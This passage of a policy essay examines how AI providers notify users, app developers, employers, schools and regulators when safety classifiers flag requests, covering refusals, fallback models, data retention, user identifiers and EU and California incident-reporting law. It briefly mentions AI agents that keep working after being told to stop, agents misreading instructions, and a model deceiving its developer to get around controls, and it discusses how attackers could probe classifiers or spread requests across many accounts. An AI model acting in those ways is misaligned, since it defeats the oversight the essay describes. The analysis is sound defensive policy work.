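| Silent weakening | The knowledge that the answer is worse, and so any chance to object or ask elsewhere | Little at first, though he can compare answers with another model's |
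| Generic notice | The subject of the suspicion, so she must guess what to change or explain | Confirmation that this request failed |
| Category only | The exact words or file that caused the flag | Very little, because he knows what he asked for |
| Delayed notice | Days or weeks in which she could have corrected a mistake | Possibly continued access, but few clues about what gave him away |
| Full reasons for verified users | Time and privacy, or the reasons themselves if she can't get verified | A motive to steal or fake a verified account |
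| Charging for refused requests | Money, whenever the flag is wrong | Nothing, and each attempt costs him more |

**Silent weakening** works best against people who aren't looking for it. In February 2026, OpenAI was sending some Codex requests to an older model, and most versions of Codex showed no notice. One paying customer noticed within hours that the tool was slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logs and found the older model's name, as he described in a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2? (2026)*. A determined attacker would look at least as hard, but a casual user probably wouldn't. Fable 5's silent weakening would have been harder to spot because the model's name stayed the same.

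It is also difficult to make a model worse at only one thing. Anthropic reports in its revised system card that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. An honest user who encountered such a failure would not have known that it was deliberate.

**A generic notice**, such as OpenAI's "This content can't be shown", at least avoids deceiving anyone. OpenAI also doesn't reveal how much risky-looking activity will lead to extra checks on a whole account or how long they will last, saying only that they are temporary and that more such activity can extend them. Hiding the limit makes sense, because if it were 20 requests a day, anyone who knew that could stop at 19. But a security researcher with a deadline can't plan her work around a limit she doesn't know. OpenAI could keep the limit secret and still show her when the current checks on her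 account will end, updating the date if she triggers more.

Naming the category in a refusal helps wrongly flagged users much more than it helps most attackers. Someone trying to get malware already knows that his request concerns cybersecurity, so he learns almost nothing from seeing the word "cybersecurity" in the refusal. A web designer whose ordinary page triggered the same classifier had no idea that was the reason, and now she knows what to explain in an appeal. The main exception is an attacker who disguised his request as something harmless. The category would show him that the disguise failed, though he could usually guess that from the refusal itself.

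If the notice quotes the sentence that triggered the flag, an honest user can see that it came from a news article in her file, but an attacker learns which sentence to change. A compromise is to say where the text came from, such as an uploaded file or a web page, without quoting it. That alone would have saved some users from searching their own messages for something they never wrote.

Verification lets a company treat some users differently without guessing who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for security professionals and for life scientists. At present these mainly give approved people more access, but they could also give them fuller explanations of flags. A hospital's security team could see which of its requests the classifier flagged and why, while an anonymous account would see only the category.

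This leaves out people who can't show the right credentials. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* directs life scientists to a programme for organisations, which is little use to a retired biologist or a student working at home. OpenAI warns that approval isn't automatic. Criminals may also try to get access through a stolen account or a front company, so the AI company still has to monitor verified users. But each fake identity takes work to create, and the AI company can trace how it got approved, which is harder with an anonymous account.

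Anthropic says it also considers "a range of account trust signals" when deciding what to block. This may spare established customers some false flags. The company doesn't list the signals, and a list would help attackers. However, two people may get different treatment for the same question, and the newer customer can't know that her account's history is part of the reason.

**Charging for refused requests** makes probing cost money without hiding anything from the user. Anthropic bills for requests refused before the model produces any output if the flag concerns biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It does not bill for such refusals in cybersecurity. It chose the billed categories because it sees few false positives in them. That is the right criterion, because the charge should fall on as few innocent people as possible.

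A short request costs little, though. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation involves 412 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. Interconnects reported a launch price of $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5, so that request would cost about 0.4 cents, and ten thousand like it would cost $41. That would hardly stop a serious attacker, although the total could become significant for someone sending millions of requests.

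Honest users with long documents can pay much more. A biologist who submits 300,000 tokens of research papers and gets a refusal would pay about $3, as much as for more than 700 of those short attempts. If another model then answers her, she pays for that too. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus at its launch, so having both models read her papers would cost about three times as much as using Opus alone, before a credit Anthropic gives for some of the repeated processing. A fairer scheme would give each account a few free refusals a month and refund the charge if an appeal succeeds. An attacker could collect free refusals by opening many accounts, so the allowance would have to be small or limited to accounts with some history.

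### Delays, and secrets that never end

Game companies have long delayed punishing cheaters. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, often waits days or weeks before banning players caught by its anti-cheat system, then bans many of them together. Delaying bans and issuing thousands at once makes it harder for the makers of cheating software to tell which version was detected and fix it.

While a ban is delayed, other players keep losing to cheaters. Delay also postpones complaints from innocent people, which often reveal a faulty check. In 2010 Valve wrongly banned about 12,000 players of a *Call of Duty* game over roughly two weeks because of a fault in its software. It lifted the bans and gave the players a free game.

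An AI company can usefully delay telling users about measures they can't see, such as an investigation into a group of connected accounts. Delaying notice of a refusal doesn't help, because the user can already see that she has no answer. During an investigation, the company could let the accounts run while it finds out who belongs to the group, then close them all on one day and explain why. This is safe only if its other safeguards still stop the group from getting anything dangerous. The delay should also have an end date that only a senior person can extend, because investigators will rarely feel ready to tell a suspect.

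Banking law goes further. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that reports suspicious activity to the government may not tell the customer that it has done so. In the United Kingdom, a bank employee who tips off a customer in a way likely to harm an investigation can go to prison for up to two years. A money launderer who learns of a report can quickly move the money, and the police may prefer to track it without the launderer knowing.

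These rules are hard on innocent customers. If a bank closes a customer's account, it may refuse to say why, because an honest explanation could reveal the report, so she may not know that there is anything to correct. US institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 US institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The rest may still be useful in a database, but most of the customers concerned were probably never under active investigation, and the US duty of secrecy still has no end date.

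AI companies sometimes face the same problem after reporting someone to the police. But banks stay silent to protect investigations, and that reason doesn't apply to ordinary flags, such as when a classifier blocks a question about toxins and nobody intends to investigate. Even in banking, the secrecy rules cover reports to the authorities, not every alert from the bank's software. Most AI companies are not subject to these laws. A bank that runs a customer chatbot is, so if a conversation leads to a report, the bank must make sure the chatbot doesn't mention the report.

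### A thousand flagged users

How much to tell users depends heavily on what share of them are attackers. Suppose a service flags 1,000 users, of whom 10 are attackers if the flag is weak and 500 are if it is strong. The table uses invented success rates. If the service tells users nothing, 10% of honest users solve their problem by rewording the request, appealing or going elsewhere, and 2% of attackers eventually get what they want. A generic notice raises these rates to 40% and 4%, naming the category raises them to 70% and 5%, and giving full reasons raises them to 90% and 20%.

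| Design | Weak flag: honest users helped (of 990) | Weak flag: attackers who succeed (of 10) | Strong flag: honest users helped (of 500) | Strong flag: attackers who succeed (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 99 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Generic notice | 396 | 0.4 | 200 | 20 |
| Category only | 693 | 0.5 | 350 | 25 |
| Full reasons | 891 | 2 | 450 | 100 |

For the weak flag, telling users the category instead of nothing helps 594 more honest users and lets 0.3 more attackers succeed, which is 1,980 honest users helped for each extra successful attacker. Giving full reasons helps another 198 honest users and lets another 1.5 attackers succeed, or 132 honest users per attacker. For the strong flag, the first step helps only 20 honest users per extra successful attacker, and the second helps only 1.3.

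How much the company should disclose then depends on the damage an attacker can cause. If a successful spammer does as much harm as leaving 10 honest users unable to solve their problem, the company should give full reasons with the weak flag and only the category with the strong one. If a successful cyberattack does as much harm as leaving 1,000 such users without a solution, the company should give only the category even with the weak flag.

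By this calculation, silence is the better choice for the strong flag and the cyberattack. Different invented numbers could change that, but silence will still be better if the danger is grave enough and there are enough attackers. Even so, the company can refuse the requests with a generic notice instead of secretly making its answers worse, accept that this gives attackers slightly more information, and have people review all 1,000 cases. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 83 hours, which is a small amount of work when half of the users may be planning a cyberattack. Honest users can then get an explanation within days. For the weak flag, the same 83 hours of review would find about 10 attackers, which may still be worthwhile for a cyberattack but not for spam.

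The table also treats the attackers as separate people. If the 500 are one group with 500 accounts, full reasons would give that group 500 pieces of information about the classifier, which it could share with others. The success rate for full reasons would then be much higher than 20%. Giving only the category would do far less harm, because every account would receive the same word.

For each classifier, a company can estimate the share of attackers among flagged users by having reviewers examine a random sample of them. Attackers who fool the reviewers will make the estimate too low, so the company should also look at what the sampled users do next. It should repeat the review when it updates a classifier, because the best notice for users flagged by the old version may be wrong for those flagged by the new one.

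## Passing flags between app developers and model providers

When someone uses a model through another company's app, the model provider can't send her any of these notices directly and depends on the app's developer to pass them on. The developer also knows things the provider doesn't, such as who the user is and whether she has caused trouble before.

### What the provider tells the developer

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks an API request, the developer's software receives the standard web code for success instead of an error, along with an empty answer and a "stop_reason" field set to "refusal". An app that checks only for errors could therefore show its user a blank reply.

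The response usually also contains a category and a short explanation. The categories are cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general one for other harms. If a refusal fits none of them, both fields are empty. Anthropic intends people to read the explanation, and its wording has become gentler. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published at the model's launch, gave an example that mentioned "violative cyber content". The current example says that the request "could enable cyber harm". This is an improvement, because developers may show the text to users unchanged, and most of those users have not violated any rules. The explanation would be better still if it included the caveat from Anthropic's documentation that harmless work can trigger the same category.

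If the developer has turned on fallback, the response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker where one model took over from another, and a record of every attempt. At launch, some streamed answers, which appear on the screen as the model writes them, lacked the marker. Anthropic has since added it, but developers can still miss a fallback. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends later requests in it straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those answers have no marker because no model refused the request, so an app that looks only for the marker would label the first weaker answer but not the later ones. Developers should rely on the record of attempts, which does show which model answered.

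In its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI instead adds up suspicious activity and, once the total passes a threshold, may suspend access and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". By then it may have counted many requests without telling the developer. Customers with zero data retention also get this error for single suspicious requests, presumably because OpenAI can't review their earlier ones.

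OpenAI gives developers more help when it stops an AI agent that may have misread its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, developers can subscribe to alerts that contain only a reference number. The developer's software uses the number to fetch the details, including the request ID, which staff can use to find the conversation in their own records. The details give OpenAI's reason as one of four broad types, such as a possibly unintended data transfer, with a description that is safe to show customers. They never include a transcript, and zero-retention customers get no description. OpenAI tells developers to show the error to the user or operator responsible for the task. This matters because the check runs alongside the agent, which may already have deleted something.

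Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, emails the customer once it has confirmed that abuse has passed a threshold. Unless the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Microsoft usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem before suspending access. That is fair, but customers can also be blocked without this process. In *OpenAI Access Blocked*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Nell (2025) described losing access while testing prompts. The error message linked to the content policy but gave no cause. Nell asked what had caused the block, how to lift it and how to prevent another once the product was live. Nineteen days later, Microsoft's support staff replied that the account was unblocked and that engineers had improved the filter, which suggests a false positive. They didn't explain what had triggered the block. An app with paying customers could lose many of them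 in 19 days.

### Why the developer needs to know

Sometimes the developer causes the flag. Anthropic says that refusals for attempts to extract the model's reasoning usually come from a prompt that asks the model to write out its thinking, for example in a scratchpad before each answer. The developer may have put that instruction in the system prompt or a tool description, where users never see it. If the developer isn't told the refusal's category, it might suspect its users, when the fix is to delete its own instruction. Retrying on another model wouldn't help, since Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category.

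Fallbacks also fail in ways that only the developer can fix. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers must request a fallback on every call, and that features such as a retry button often build their own calls and omit that request. A user might get an answer from the weaker model, click "try again" hoping for a better one, and get a refusal. She would probably think she had done something wrong.

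Developers sometimes need to know more than the category of a flag. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, an August 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described building a tool that let users export their own account records. A classifier could plausibly mistake this for data theft. The developer had already been through an appeal and wanted to know how to build such features without triggering enforcement again. OpenAI could answer that without revealing its detection rules, for instance by publishing a list of ordinary programming tasks that its classifiers often flag by mistake.

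The developer also needs the information to protect the app's other users, because both OpenAI and Anthropic may hold the whole account responsible for what its users do. In the forum thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, after another developer received a policy warning from OpenAI, people recommended rejecting every request that OpenAI's free moderation tool flagged while working on something better. They also suggested tagging requests with internal user numbers to find the people responsible. Rejecting every flagged request would block many innocent ones, but a developer who can't tell which user caused the warning has few alternatives.

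### Identifiers that don't reveal a name

A developer can make an end-user identifier by hashing the person's email address. The same address always produces the same identifier, so the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this for apps with individual users, and says it allows OpenAI to give developers "more actionable feedback" about violations. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session identifier, but an abuser can get a new one by starting a new session.

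Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match, so hashing a user's address may not hide it. A random code is safer, because only the developer has the table that links it to a person. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the documentation for a service that passes requests to many models, allows either. Vercel sends the same code to whichever provider handles the request, so if two providers compared their records, they could see that they had served the same person. A different code for each provider would prevent that. Whatever code is used, a user can still reveal who she is, for example by pasting in her CV.

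Suppose an app has 10,000 users who each send about 20 requests a day, or about 200,000 in total. The classifier flags one in 1,000 harmless requests, or about 200 a day. One user is trying to build malware, and the classifier flags 300 of his requests a day.

| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider sees each day | 500 flags from one account | 300 flags from one code, and one or two from each of about 200 others |
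| Whom the provider can block | The whole app | The user with 300 flags |
| Innocent users who lose access | 9,999 | None, if the code belongs to the right person |
| Cost of a seven-day block to innocent users | About 70,000 days of access | None |

Without user identifiers, the provider can't tell whether 300 flags came from one person or 300 different people. Blocking the app for a week would stop the abuser from using it, but he could move to another app, and the other users would lose about 70,000 days of access between them.

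The developer can often do this sorting itself. If the provider returns a refusal for each flagged request, as Anthropic does, the developer can tell which user sent it. By the end of the first day, the developer could see that 300 of the 500 refusals went to one user, and deal with that user before the provider sends a warning. If the provider only issues warnings for the developer's whole account, the developer has to search its own logs, and may not have kept any.

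In practice, false flags are less evenly spread than in this example. Someone who teaches a computer security course might trigger 40 a day. A high count therefore doesn't prove abuse, and the provider or developer should ask about the user before blocking them. A careful abuser could also open 150 accounts and send two bad requests a day from each, so that each account looked like it belonged to an unlucky innocent user. An app of this size with only innocent users would normally have about two users with two flags on the same day, so the provider could tell that something was wrong but not whom to block.

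Identifiers are also only as reliable as the developer who sends them. If a developer sent the same code for every user, the provider would cut off the whole app by blocking that code. A dishonest developer could hide an abuser by sending a new code with every request. Identifiers remain optional at OpenAI, but the risk of having a whole app cut off gives developers a strong incentive to send them.

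OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, which is a serious flaw because it also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If a developer is sure that a blocked biology teacher is innocent, it can follow that instruction and lose her as a user, or give her a new identifier and risk its own account. OpenAI lets developers route warnings and blocks to their own support staff, which might give them time to object before a warning becomes a block. OpenAI should not block identifiers permanently until it can reverse those blocks.

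### What the developer has to tell the provider

Developers have few duties to report to the provider. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its ordinary abuse logs responsible for their users' conduct and for any reporting the law requires. The law may require an app to report child abuse images to the national clearing house, for instance, but that is not a duty to tell OpenAI about each abusive user. The EU AI Act does require companies that use high-risk AI systems to inform the provider of serious incidents.

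A developer who confirms a case of misuse should usually tell the provider, mainly about the method used. Each developer assigns its own user codes, so the provider can't match "user 7f3a" in one app to the same person in another. But it can use the wording that got past its classifier to protect every other app on the same model. The developer can remove names and personal details from the example it sends. The developer should also say what it did about the user, since that may persuade the provider not to act against the developer's whole account.

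Without such reports, a provider that stores nothing can easily miss misuse spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of AI agents that keep working after someone tells them to stop and of people who coordinate across accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the use of stolen passwords and access keys, which is hard to spot without a record of how the customer normally uses the model. The customer is then the victim and would want to know.

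Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep a flagged session in Claude Code, its coding tool, for up to two years even if the customer has zero retention. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse so that staff can review them. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Staff may then read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to an honest company whose user is under suspicion, but it gives a dishonest company time to stop or move elsewhere.

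### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule began on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. The rule applies on every cloud, and Anthropic may keep data longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode customers' earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could avoid the rule by staying on older models.

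*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, didn't run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. The article also cites an August report in which Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the retention rule, and that the company could lose business if its rivals didn't adopt one too.

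The customers' strongest objection is that much of the text isn't theirs to share. A law firm holds its clients' secrets, and a bank holds information that could move share prices. Anthropic reports that many customers must follow rules about who may see such material, and have staff trained and cleared to handle it. If customers let another company store the data, they also have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Anthropic's promise not to train on the data doesn't resolve any of these problems. Stored text can also leak, or a court can demand it. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers, because it had never kept their data.

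Anthropic's reason for the rule is also sound, because nobody can find a pattern in deleted requests. Its announcement mentions "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but gives no figure for how many attacks the stored data exposed. That figure would be the most useful one for deciding whether 30 days is justified or seven would be enough.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns across requests, but it sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system reached public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy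 for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) also reports that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In the meantime Anthropic has offered some customers zero retention on Fable models, but generally only for their own internal applications, which is less help to a developer whose app serves the public.

OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August.

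| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who receives a flag | Who can read the flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud host | Anthropic or the cloud host | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's own cloud storage | The customer | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's under keys the customer controls | The customer gets the full alert, OpenAI only its category and severity | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

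Both systems let the customer avoid showing confidential information to outsiders, but they give it work that the provider used to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank has people for this, but a small engineering firm may have nobody who can tell whether a flagged biology question is dangerous.

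Anthropic's design is also weak when the customer is the one misusing the model. A flag about a company that is secretly developing malware would go to that company. The classifiers that check each request would still block the worst requests, and Anthropic can choose its customers carefully, but a single dishonest employee who also reads the alerts could cause the same problem. Customers should therefore send each serious flag to at least two people in different departments. OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI still learns the category and severity of each flag and can ask questions when severe flags accumulate. But OpenAI may punish a customer based on a label that its own staff can't check, and an innocent customer may then have to hand over confidential text to defend itself.

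In both systems, the provider's software still has to read the text to scan it. In August, DeepLearning.AI complained in its article that neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit.

### What employers and schools should see

According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised that its new system would give customers "complete privacy". The customer here is the company, not the employee. Someone at an employee's own firm might read her flagged conversation under the new system, instead of a stranger at Anthropic as under the 30-day rule. Most people would prefer the stranger, because a stranger has no say in their promotion.

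An employer still has good reasons to read flagged conversations. If someone is using an employee's stolen password to plan a cyberattack, the security team needs the full record immediately, and the employee benefits too. Anthropic argues that human reviewers can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. A label alone can do more harm than the full text. A manager who learns only that a hospital pharmacist triggered a "biology" flag may wonder about her for months, when a reviewer could have quickly closed the case by seeing that she asked about a vaccine.

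But a reviewer who opens the whole conversation to check one flagged sentence will also see everything else in it. Between two work questions, the pharmacist may have asked about her pregnancy, a lump in her breast or how to join a union.

By default, the employer's safety reviewer should receive the flag's category, time and severity and a code for the user, but no text and no name. If that isn't enough, the reviewer can record a reason and then open the flagged passage and the few messages around it. Line managers shouldn't have access. Anthropic already limits and logs its own staff's access similarly, and customers who take over the reviewing should do the same. Only the owner of a company workspace can set up OpenAI's feed of alerts about its agents, and OpenAI says that being an administrator isn't enough. This restriction protects employees less if the owner then sends every alert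 to a channel that the whole office reads.

European law supports telling employees in advance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages to his brother and fiancée on an account he was supposed to use for work. The court found a breach of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content of his messages. A general rule against private use wasn't enough warning. By the same reasoning, a company that reviews flagged chats should tell its staff so, and say who does the reviewing, before they start using the assistant. American employers have more freedom to monitor accounts they provide, but they would also be wise to warn staff.

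Schools should usually receive less information about refusals and act faster on signs of distress. With a classifier as sensitive to biology as Fable 5's was at launch, a school that received a name with every flag would soon have records on everyone in its biology class. The school doesn't need to know about individual refusals, and it could judge from monthly totals by category whether the tool suits the course.

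Distress flags need different handling. Suppose a tutoring chatbot flags 20 pupils for possible self-harm in a term, and four of them are at risk. If the school counsellor receives only the names and the category, she can speak to each pupil for 15 minutes, or five hours in all. Sixteen of those talks will be unnecessary, and some will be awkward. Reading all 20 conversations first might save her a few hours, but it would expose the private thoughts of 16 pupils who weren't at risk, and some of the four might never trust the school again. She should see the relevant passage only if the flag suggests immediate danger or the pupil refuses to talk. The head teacher and the class teacher don't need to see it.

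A school should also think carefully before storing the text. In the United States, the federal law FERPA generally lets parents of pupils under 18 inspect the school's records about their child. A saved transcript could count as such a record, so a parent might be able to read a chat in which the child described being afraid of that parent. OpenAI's parental alerts avoid this because parents can't read the conversations. A school can get most of the same protection by recording that the counsellor spoke to the pupil, but not what the pupil typed.

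### Who tells the end user

The developer should tell the user, because it is the only party that knows how to reach her. She also chose the developer's app, and may never have heard of the company whose model it uses. An employer or school that provides the app should tell her about any decision it makes itself, such as opening her conversation. The rules about delay after a police report still apply.

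The provider has to make this possible. A developer can't explain a flag that it doesn't understand, and Anthropic's refusal gives neither the words that caused it nor any indication of whether a person has looked at it. For a single refusal, an honest developer can still write something like this invented notice:

> An automated check by the company that runs our AI model flagged your question as possibly related to cybersecurity, so a different model answered it. These checks are often wrong. We have not restricted your account. If this is getting in the way of your work, you can reply to this message and we will ask the company to look into it. Your reference number is 48213.

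The reference number lets the developer find the request and quote its ID to the provider's support staff without revealing who the user is. If the user wrote to the provider herself, she would have to describe a classifier she has never seen.

Some developers will prefer not to tell users about a flag. A developer whose app advertises Fable has little reason to say that Opus wrote the answer, and one who blames "a technical problem" avoids an awkward conversation. Providers could require developers to show a short notice, at least when a different model answers or the user loses access. Anthropic and OpenAI already set conditions on how developers use their models, so this wouldn't be unusual. A small developer could comply by showing the provider's own explanation and a contact address.

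Providers should also give users a way to learn about a flag when the developer doesn't tell them. A public page could let anyone enter the reference number of a refused request and see its category, its date and whether a person had reviewed it. The developer would have to display that number in the app. An attacker who used the page would learn only the category, which he could usually guess. The provider would have to keep this small record for a few weeks but would not need to store the question, so even a customer with zero data retention could accept it.

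## Reporting to regulators

A company rarely has to tell a regulator about a single flag. Most reporting duties begin only when someone has been hurt or a company has lost control of a model. California will also require yearly totals, which don't describe individual conversations.

### When a flag becomes an incident

In the EU, reporting to regulators depends on harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*).

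If a classifier blocks a question about poisons, the company has nothing to report, but it may well have to report if the user gets past the classifier and poisons someone. It would have the same duty without the flag, but a regulator will want to know about the flag because it shows that the company had some warning.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. An example is a classifier stopping someone who was planning a poisoning. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but if an incident follows, their report on it must include any pattern of near misses that seems connected.

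California sets the bar much higher. Its law on frontier models, SB 53, requires reports of a "critical safety incident", and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
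- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

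SB 53 would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which had too few victims to count as a catastrophe. Even with more victims, it would not have met the definition, because a person carried it out and a gun is not one of the listed weapons.

Only the deception category requires no harm, and it concerns the model's behavior, not the user's. A flag on an AI agent that hid something from its developer is therefore more likely to become reportable in California than a flag on a user who asked for something terrible.

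### The EU AI Act

The Act's terms are confusing for anyone used to the AI industry's. A small firm that builds an app on another company's model and sells the app under its own name is the "provider" of an AI system, and a school that uses the app is the "deployer". The firm has the heavier reporting duty, although it didn't train the model.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as marking exams, sorting job applications or ranking emergency calls, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because some of its users are dangerous.

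The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) in the country where the incident happened. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and tell the Commission about the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted.

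Under an amendment in the European Commission's *Article 75*, some reports go instead to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office generally receives reports on high-risk systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It also receives reports on high-risk systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category that has included ChatGPT's search since August.

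Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. The Commission's draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

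Almost none of this has any effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates. Article 26 and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for products. Article 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, so it formally applies, but a company can fairly say that no system is legally high-risk yet.

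The delay will last longer for existing systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before December 2027 will come under the rules only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission is also late with its guidance, which the Act required by August 2025. It published only a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

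### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For the companies behind the best-known chatbots, the code matters more at present. A separate part of the AI Act, Article 55, has required them since August 2025 to report serious incidents involving their most capable models to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The code specifies what "without undue delay" means in days. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a company can comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

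A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

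The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the company has done or recommends. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. It must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and how anyone got round the safeguards. For a flagged conversation, those inputs could be the user's messages.

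### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes nearly every firm that only builds apps. Covered companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

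The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it isn't a duty to warn about dangerous users. For example, a user's credible threat to shoot someone tomorrow doesn't trigger it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large AI developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, and that the state would set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Amendments have since brought the act's definitions close to California's. Illinois has also enacted incident-reporting requirements for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

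Because three states set separate deadlines, a company could have to file three reports on one event. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law or guidance document as at least equivalent to the state's requirements, and a company can then follow that instead. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) noted that the federal government was still working through the same questions in November 2026.

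### Yearly totals on suicide referrals

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can include general assistants. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, counts ChatGPT and Gemini as companion chatbots when people use them for companionship. Most of the law took effect in January 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*, but the reporting requirement does not start until 1 July 2027.

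From then on, each operator must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how often it referred users to a crisis service, and describe its protocols for suicidal users. The report may not contain anything that identifies a user. The office will publish data from the reports on its website.

### The duties and their deadlines

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
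|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Organisations that use a high-risk system | The system's provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | A serious incident they have identified | Immediately | No. Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
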